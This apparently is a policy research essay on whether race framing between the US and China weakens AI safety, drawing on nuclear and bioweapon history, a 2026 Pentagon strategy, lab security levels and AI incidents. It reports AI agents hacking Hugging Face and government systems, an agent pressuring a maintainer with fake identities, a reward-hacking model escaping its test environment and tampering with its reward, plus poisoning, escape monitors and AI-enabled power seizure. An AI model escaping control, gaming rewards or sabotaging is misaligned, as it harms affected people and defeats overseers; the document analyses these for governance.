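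Fear of a surprise attack also left leaders very little time to check a warning. In November 1979 American computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Both governments could have made a mistaken war less likely by keeping their missiles at lower readiness, but neither did because each feared losing its missiles before it could fire them. This is the clearest nuclear case of rivalry loosening a safety rule.

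Rivals can help each other avoid accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's work on American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Such help required more trust when the technology was complex, because explaining it could expose sensitive information. An American laboratory that found a reliable way to control its AI might have the same difficulty sharing the method with China.

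### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst example for those who argue that security establishments take loss of control seriously. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. They estimated that the plant might have released less than a gram of spores. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian branch, said colleagues had told him that workers removed a clogged air filter and the next shift started the machines without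 replacing it.

Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The Soviet government then moved production to Kazakhstan. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so this leak could not have started a pandemic, but the programme also worked on smallpox. A field test of smallpox probably caused a 1971 outbreak that killed three people in the Kazakh city of Aralsk.

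Laboratories can leak without rivalry between countries. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England and killed a medical photographer. An official inquiry published its findings, and within a few years only two laboratories officially kept the virus. The Soviet government could not investigate in public without admitting it had broken a treaty. It kept breaking that treaty partly because many of its officials believed the United States was cheating too. Rivalry therefore helped to keep a dangerous programme going and to prevent others from learning from the accident, though it didn't cause the missing filter.

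| Case | Did officials recognise the danger from their own side? | Did rivalry loosen the safety rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Yes, before the first test | No, but the rule cost almost no time |
| Accidental nuclear explosions | Yes, and they set strict standards | Yes, when safety reduced readiness |
| False alarms | Yes | Yes, because both sides wanted to be able to launch within minutes |
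| Soviet biological weapons | To some extent, but they hid it | Yes, mainly by prolonging the programme and keeping it secret |

Security establishments took dangers from their own weapons seriously in most of these cases. They were much less willing to act when safety required moving more slowly than the enemy, as it would with AI. The nuclear record may also look better than it should, because people who study it live in a world where no accident started a war.

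### Why rivals neglect dangers they share

In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why great powers so often fail to treat threats to all of humanity as emergencies. He argues that leaders can see a dangerous technology as a threat to everyone or to their own nation, and that rivalry pushes them towards the national view. They then worry that the enemy might have the weapon, and their solution is to have more of it themselves.

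The Baruch Plan fits Hatz's theory. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites research that found the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. American support for the plan also weakened as the Cold War began. Both governments understood that atomic weapons threatened everyone, but each worried more about what the other would do with them.

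Great powers sometimes avoid this failure. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But neither gained a military advantage from those chemicals, whereas both the United States and China expect one from AI.

Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the 2026 paper on the triple risk of an AI race, had earlier offered an explanation that depends less on rivalry. In *Nuclear War as a Predictable Surprise* (2022), he argued that people neglect disasters that are unlikely in any given year, and that nuclear deterrence brings its benefits now while future generations bear much of the expected harm. Suppose a policy carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. The risk is about 2% over a four-year presidential term and 22% over fifty years, so a president who keeps the policy will probably leave office before anything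 goes wrong. This reason for neglect would be weaker if AI became dangerous within a few years, as some forecasters expect.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the damage happens when officials decide how much risk to accept. Safety engineers set a threshold above which someone must act, then test whether a system stays below it. They trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later worked on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. He thought engineers should measure the risk and leave democratic institutions to decide how much to accept.

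Khlaaf and West say AI companies and some AI safety organisations have now taken over that decision. These groups invoke a race with China and speculative "existential" risks to justify putting unreliable AI into military systems that would fail older safety tests. They also use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely, so a system can appear to meet a standard it has never met. Khlaaf and West expect these systems to weaken the armed forces they were supposed to strengthen, because enemies could exploit the systems' flaws.

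Comparing AI risk with Starr's limit shows how much the standards could change. A ten per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years would give each person about a one per cent chance of dying from it each year, a hundred times Starr's limit. But Starr's career also supports the defenders. He helped to develop the Hiroshima bomb, thought President Truman was right to use it, and set his thresholds during an arms race. So rivalry does not have to lower safety standards, and whether it does for AI depends on what officials now decide.

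### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" comes from the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department, issued on 9 January. The rest of the strategy turns this preference into procedures:

- Testing, evaluation and certification are on a list of possible "blockers", along with rules on hiring and data sharing. Officials must remove any such rules that hold up rapid experimentation and use.
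- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The armed forces should be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- The main AI projects, one of which covers battle planning "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", must report every month on how fast they deploy. The strategy has no equivalent measure for safety.

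Hegseth justified all this by calling military AI a race. This is the clearest evidence that race framing can lower the safety threshold inside a security establishment. The strategy's public text does not mention loss of control, though there is also a classified annex.

It is less clear how much testing the department has cut. Some certification is paperwork that adds no safety, and the board can't waive laws. Hegseth didn't define alignment, so he may have meant chatbots that give clumsy answers rather than systems that resist correction. Court records from 2026 indicate that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use.

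The Navy later adopted the same ranking of risks, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy wants to run language models and AI agents on warships, where they must keep working even if an enemy jams communications. A crew cut off this way could not ask experts on shore why a system was misbehaving. The Decoder also reports that the department's main AI platform grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

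The argument that commanders will reject weapons that don't obey is weaker when disobedience is rare. Commanders will notice and reject a system that often ignores orders, but they may keep one that almost never does. If each of the platform's 1.5 million users gave it one task a day, a fault that occurred once in a million tasks would still happen about three times every two days. Most of these tasks are routine office work, so most faults would do little harm, but a system that is useful to nearly all its users can still be unsafe to put in charge of weapons.

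### The dispute with Anthropic

In his strategy, Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts. The department had asked Anthropic for such a clause in autumn 2025. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits on military use but kept two, which banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

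The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March.

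Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, justified the label in a memo. He warned that Claude might contain hidden biases or back doors, that its behaviour might drift, and that Anthropic might disable it during a war. The armed forces, he argued, would then depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Some of this resembles concern about loss of control, but Michael treated it as a fault of the supplier. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once the department had installed it, and ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism.

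In September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different law, upholding a parallel designation by two votes to one. It found that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deceit and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United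 States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing.

The department had a serious reason for its position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that armed forces can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The defenders are right that an army wants a system that obeys, but the department mainly feared that Claude would obey Anthropic instead. It showed much less concern that a model might obey nobody. Gregory Katsas, one of the appeals judges, came close to raising this at a hearing in May when he asked about the concern that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

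The dispute is weaker evidence about race framing than the January strategy. Trump and Hegseth talked mostly about who commands the armed forces and what they saw as the company's left-wing politics, not about China. The department also found other suppliers. OpenAI soon agreed to run its models on classified networks, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has similar red lines, which it protects with contractual and technical safeguards.

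### Government testing of advanced models

Civilian agencies provide better evidence that governments worry about their own side's AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how people could lose control of them. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes the most serious case. An agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

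The institute's own precautions failed when it let the agents reach the real internet. But it published the failure, whereas the Soviet government hid the one in Sverdlovsk. The institute's name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, but it has continued to study loss of control. At least in Britain, a government can treat AI as a security matter without losing interest in the danger from its own side's systems.

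American testing concentrates more on misuse. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examines whether models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. Companies can decline the pre-release review that Trump ordered in June 2026. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CyberScoop that the administration had tried to balance security with other aims without making its AI order regulatory.

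The Decoder reports that the government nevertheless initially blocked an American company, Anthropic, from releasing its Fable 5 model to the public. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, thought Washington feared that foreigners would get around the model's safeguards and use it for hacking. If he is right, officials were willing to delay a product during a race to keep it from enemies. Delaying a public release does little to prevent loss of control, because the company can still use the model internally.

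### Responses to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test. The incident is a good test of the defenders' argument because no enemy was involved, so officials who worried only about China had nobody to blame. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company and that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence.

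The White House's first response was limited. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Some members of Congress went further. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already proposed that companies have the National Security Agency test their most powerful models before release. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its test environments.

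Lieu's bill comes close to what the defenders predict, because it would give a security agency the power to act against a domestic system that nobody had misused. But Lieu, Warner and the committee members who wrote to OpenAI all belonged to the opposition party, and none ran a security agency. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and had tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Former officials had warned in August that agents might stray into government systems.

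The administration did more that autumn, when it proposed the incident channel with China and signed the White House Accord. In both, it treated loss of control as a real danger, but neither measure requires an American company to slow down.

### Whose AI officials worry about

Officials have acted most firmly when they could name a human adversary.

| What officials fear | What they have done | Strength of the evidence |
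|---|---|---|
| An enemy's AI | Restricted chip exports and ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster | Strong: binding rules and orders |
| Misuse | Tested models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and delayed the release of Fable 5 | Fairly strong: government tests and at least one blocked release |
| Their own AI | Studied loss of control in Britain, planned research on controlling AI in the United States, tested models before military use, and agreed on an incident channel with China | Moderate for concern, weak for willingness to slow down |

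The usual claim that security officials dismiss loss of control as science fiction is therefore too strong, at least since the break-ins of 2026. But the defenders also expect security establishments to insist on control even when it causes delays, and the US defence department's own strategy suggests otherwise. Security agencies may still help with narrower problems, such as protecting models from theft, where safety and winning the race require the same measures.

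Concern about loss of control may also grow. The Pentagon set its strictest nuclear standards after a series of accidents, and AI has now had several accidents that did limited damage. But the armed forces could redesign the bomb after a B-52 crash, while an accident with a sufficiently capable AI system might be impossible to recover from.

An official could check whether the defenders are becoming right by watching the Barrier Removal Board. It would be a good sign if the department stopped the board from waiving tests of control. A better sign would be a decision to keep a useful model out of service because it had failed such a test, even while China was deploying a similar one.

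## Checking what security discipline changes inside AI laboratories

Even officials who worry little about losing control of their own side's AI might make the companies that build it more careful. AI laboratories began as research groups and start-ups, and closer ties to the state would bring them background checks, access limits, guarded computers, mandatory accident reports and a chain of command. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the laboratories protected their secrets so badly that they were effectively handing them to China, and that only the government could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

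The most valuable of these secrets are a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. RAND (2024) explains that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone who has a model's weights can run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a little shorter than a word). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief can remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy.

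### How well laboratories guard their models

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels according to which attackers a laboratory could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and ordinary insiders |
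| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| 5 | Most of those powers' top-priority operations |

For level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 people who are years ahead of public knowledge. Their task force of company and government specialists wants laboratories to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

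The laboratories are a long way from it. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said this was "well below what you need" against China (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

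Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed its security without access to its internal systems. But in August Anthropic had itself described both sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new hacking methods as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said no other leading developer could stop them either (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The defenders are therefore right that security is poor for a technology this powerful.

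### Which danger each practice reduces

Better security would help against some dangers much more than others.

| Practice | Theft and sabotage | A model that misbehaves | Wrong goals in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Makes theft much harder | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere | No effect |
| Vetting staff | Keeps out some spies and saboteurs | Little effect | Keeps out some people who might plant hidden goals |
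| Access limits and logging | Limit what one insider can take | Limit what the model can reach and record what it does | No effect |
| Incident reporting | Warns other companies | Warns other companies | Helps if developers find the cause and fix it |
| Chain of command | Settles who must respond | Gives someone the authority to shut the model down | No effect |

Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping them in enclaves whose outgoing connections are physically too slow to copy them out quickly. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the connection allows ten gigabytes a day, stealing them would take 200 days, even for an attacker who had defeated every other defence. The same limit would slow a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer.

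A ten-page description of a new training method would take about a second to send over that connection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways research ideas can escape, including some that need only a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Distillation doesn't require the weights either, and American security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing it systematically (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Guarding the weights perfectly would therefore preserve only part of a lead, and how much that matters for safety depends on what the leader does with the lead.

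Vetting also leaves a gap if a company checks only its own employees. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw stayed open for several weeks, although nobody took any model weights.

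Access limits and logging protect best against a misbehaving model. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic installed a monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes earlier changes that protect against both thieves and misbehaving models, such as blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic acknowledges that containment and monitoring don't address why a model took a dangerous action.

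An experiment by Anthropic shows that at least part of the cause lies in the company's own training tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the original model nor the company's public models misbehaved to the same degree. A background check or a firewall would not have caught this fault in the training tasks.

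Security can still stop outsiders from making a model's goals worse. A saboteur could slip poisoned text into the training data so that the model behaves badly when given a certain phrase. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to isolate and screen all outside data, but admit that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned text. They also count a misaligned model as an insider threat, although their first draft has no measures specifically for this threat. Thiergart thinks containment could allow time to find better solutions but could not hold a superintelligence indefinitely.

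A chain of command gives someone clear authority to halt a training run that worries the staff, but that person can just as easily order them to continue. Hegseth's strategy includes a board for waiving requirements, which suggests that the current US defence department would be more likely to order them to continue.

### What secrecy costs

Security rules that keep out spies also keep out people who might find mistakes. Much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in AI models comes from company reports and outside testers. Zvi (2026) was at first sceptical of Anthropic's regular risk reports but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had voluntarily revealed a good deal, some of it alarming. If the government classified such findings, other laboratories might repeat the mistakes, and independent researchers could not check a company's explanations.

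Closer ties to the state could improve the sharing of safety information among approved companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that competitors who exchange this information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a government agency or another intermediary. Sharing through an intermediary would spread warnings among the leading American laboratories, but it would not help universities, or a Chinese laboratory about to make the same error, unless someone published the warnings.

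The United States has already tried some of this secrecy. Trump's June 2026 order called for classified tests of advanced models, and critics complained that companies had no written standards to meet and no way to appeal, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including those in the United States, from using two new Claude models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone from using them until the government lifted the ban on 30 June.

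Thiergart says that many of the AI laboratories' technical staff are not US citizens, that American security clearances take too long, and that the usual practice of dividing secret work into sealed compartments would reduce productivity too much. A laboratory that had to remove its foreign staff would lose safety researchers too.

Employees would also find it harder to object in public. In July 2026, 1,324 people at AI companies signed a letter asking for international work on ways to slow automated AI development. WDBO reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September, saying that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. Staff on a classified project could still resign or sign a general letter, but they could go to prison for publishing the evidence behind their concern. A protected channel to Congress would preserve some of this check on the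 companies, but only if the members who heard a complaint had the knowledge and will to act on it.

Secrecy can also make a rival more suspicious, but security and openness don't always conflict. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware built to protect model weights could also prove to other countries how the owner is using them. If engineers can make that work, the hardware would support an agreement to slow AI development.

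### One government-led project or several guarded companies

Aschenbrenner wanted to go further than guarding private companies. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running its own AGI project, with the leading researchers working in secure facilities. He thought no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence and that a government project would have a sounder chain of command.

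In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively rejects merging the Western projects into one. It agrees that a merger would reduce racing between them but is unsure how it would affect racing with China. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, but China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment would be politically harder.

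Forethought is also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the state, but it would be a more tempting target. In a hypothetical example, three companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, so the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A merged project would be much safer if its risk stayed at 10%, but less safe if it attracted enough attacks to raise that risk above 27%. If the government instead helped each of the three companies cut its risk to 3%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 9% without a merger.

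Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power in a small group. Competing companies can examine each other's systems and expose wrongdoing, and customers can switch to a competitor. Without competitors, a small group could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to them and use it to seize power. The government could write checks and balances into the project, but whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore them. Katzke and Futerman think that racing adds to this danger, because a project that must be fast and secret leaves no room for public input. These arguments are speculative, since nobody has built such a system, but the loss they describe might be permanent.

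*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that with a single project, a later halt would involve fewer developers, which is an advantage for people who want AI to slow down. The project could also switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. Both depend on the project's leaders wanting to stop, which seems unlikely if they were appointed to win the race.

Several proposals would give the state or its allies partial control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a partnership between companies and several democracies, led by the United States. The partnership's security would fall between that of a national project and that of a private company, and more people might accept it as legitimate. Forethought has since discussed a model based on Intelsat, the American-led consortium that began running communications satellites in the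 1960s. Member countries would share AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of treating it as a weapon. Either arrangement would spread power more widely, though each new member would give spies another way in.

### Whether laboratories need a race to become secure

American politicians have talked of an AI race for years, but that alone has not been enough to move the two best-known laboratories above level 3. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks companies should "be required to do a lot more". In mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported no sign that the government would require more.

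Anthropic's biggest security effort had more immediate causes. From April 2026 the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It said it did this because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its own use of AI agents had outgrown its old controls. Fear of foreign spies was probably part of this, but that fear doesn't depend on believing that coming second in the AI race would be a disaster.

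A race also gives companies a reason to avoid strict security. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which would slow development. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead, a theft would erase its lead, and strict security would shorten that lead by three months. If the leader thinks theft is 40% likely and security would cut that to 10%, security raises its expected lead from 7.2 months to 8.1. But if it thinks theft is only 20% likely, its expected lead without strict security is 9.6 months, and even perfect security would reduce that to nine. A developer that cares only about its lead would then refuse strict security, though one that also worries about what a thief might do with the model could still accept it.

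Customers and insurers can supply some of the missing pressure, but most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and that spending $300 million a year on security would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. Each year, the company would avoid an expected loss of $80 million, which is less than it spent, while society as a whole would avoid about $2.1 billion. An insurer that covered only the company's own loss would have no reason to demand the extra security. It would have a reason if courts made the company pay for other people's losses, but no company could pay for a true catastrophe. Customers have even less influence over models that a laboratory uses only internally.

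That leaves regulation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and set out four options for AI:

- a law that obliges developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, with inspections, penalties and protection for whistleblowers
- security conditions for companies that want to sell AI to the federal government
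- a certificate run by the industry, which companies could lose if they broke its rules
- voluntary cooperation, including help from the government with testing defences and vetting staff.

They expect the law to improve security the most and to cost companies the most. They also think it is the only one of the four that could set an industry-wide standard high enough to keep out foreign states. None of the four requires describing AI as a race, although a sense of danger from China might help the law pass Congress.

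Ordinary regulation can impose strict safety and security measures, as it has in civil nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies founded an institute to inspect each other's plants, and their insurer later began considering its ratings. The federal regulator keeps inspectors at every plant and requires armed guards. Fear of another accident drove most of this, and no one had to claim that the United States was racing another country to build reactors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would copy parts of this system, with government hazard levels for AI models and independent examiners inside the companies. AI would be harder to regulate this way because a reactor's design stays the same for decades, while a laboratory may change its models every few months.

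One limit of the nuclear rules also supports the defenders. American regulations don't require a power company to protect its reactors against an attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's job. AI laboratories at levels 4 and 5 similarly need the government to provide secret intelligence about foreign hackers, and perhaps vetting, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. A civilian regulator could still be in charge. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators could draw on the security agencies' expertise when setting standards. An official who wants better-guarded laboratories could therefore ask for that help by describing the threat from spies, without promising to win a race.

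## Checking whether a leading country could use its lead for safety

Better-guarded laboratories would help a country keep its lead in AI. Defenders of race framing think a large lead would make everyone safer, because the country in front could afford to be careful. Their argument has three steps:

1. A country gets so far ahead that it has months to spare.
2. It spends those months making its AI safe, and no rival overtakes it.
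3. It uses the advantage it has left to set safety terms for other countries.

The 2013 race model supports the second step when every team knows all the teams' strengths. The leader's safety is then s = Δ/e, which rises with its lead, Δ, and falls with its enmity, e. But the leader in the model always takes as much care as its lead allows, and a real government or company might not.

### The main versions

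In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner wanted the lead mainly for the time it would provide. He argued that a country two months ahead would have no margin for safety, whereas one two years ahead could give up part of its lead to work on controlling superintelligence. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the democracies would win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

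Amodei put more weight on bargaining power. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and build a strong military advantage. The coalition would offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off joining. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) added that members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other, and would have to reject the use of AI for repression.

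Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for the US lead over China. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which leaves time for democracies to set the rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper warns that companies in both countries would then release models without enough testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

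Much of its safety evidence concerns Chinese laboratories. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American front-runner, but they don't show that American companies become more careful as their lead grows. Better evidence for that is Anthropic's safety policy, in which the company promises to delay dangerous models while it has a significant lead.

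In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions seven of the paper's assumptions, including that a large American lead would be safer. He quotes the 2013 race report's finding that adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger, but that finding concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. The report does suggest a different weakness in the argument for a large lead. A leader that can't see its rival's progress doesn't know how many months it has to spare, so Chinese secrecy would make an American lead less useful for safety.

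### How large the lead is

The United States is ahead, but probably by less than a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that every leading model since 2023 had been American, and that the best Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Lifland (2026) wrote in December that safety would need many years of slower development and that the American lead was "nowhere near that long", in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used.

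America's lead in computing power is much larger. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a country with one eleventh of its rival's computing power would need roughly 18 to 21 months to reach the rival's present level. That falls within Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months, so the target is plausible if computing power matters most and little else reaches China.

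But a good deal does reach China, which would help explain why the actual gap is smaller. Anthropic names three routes: smuggled chips, rented computers in other countries, and distillation. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese developers also have talented engineers and can read published research, so closing all three routes might widen the gap by less than the calculation suggests.

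The limits seem to hold Chinese companies back. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of chips is one of their main constraints, and one said that access to restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. It is too early to tell whether the November 2026 limits on chips in foreign data centres have widened the gap, because new models take months to train.

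The lead is also insecure, since the leading laboratories can't yet keep out a determined state. A single theft of model weights could wipe out a lead of several months in model quality, though not the lead in chips. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a country that can run ten times as many copies of the same model as its rival would soon pull ahead again. Anthropic adds that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also requires a fair amount of computing power.

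Ding's other main objection is that none of this is as urgent as Anthropic claims. He points out in ChinAI that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the company now says 2028. The paper also predicts that armed forces will use new AI abilities within weeks, but Ding found that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, chip controls look worse, because they give China time and a reason to build a chip industry that nobody else can restrict.

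Ding wrote this in May, and the case for fast progress has since grown stronger. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Faster progress in laboratories doesn't refute Ding's point that armies and economies change slowly, which weakens the case for fearing a brief Chinese lead. But the case for having months to spare still stands, because a model can escape control before any army has adopted it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

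### Whose lead it is

The leading American AI company may not be able to use all of America's lead over China for safety work. Suppose China is eight months behind that company and a second American company is one month behind it. The leader can spend only one month on extra safety work before its domestic rival overtakes it. If the American government made both companies slow down together, they could use all eight months.

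Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the companies as in an "outright race" for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic ahead. He opposes letting Amodei set the pace, whose company was preparing to sell shares and talking of a market worth $30 trillion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem in July, when Altman was already saying developers might have to pace their work. OpenAI had paused its model training because of the Hugging Face break-in.

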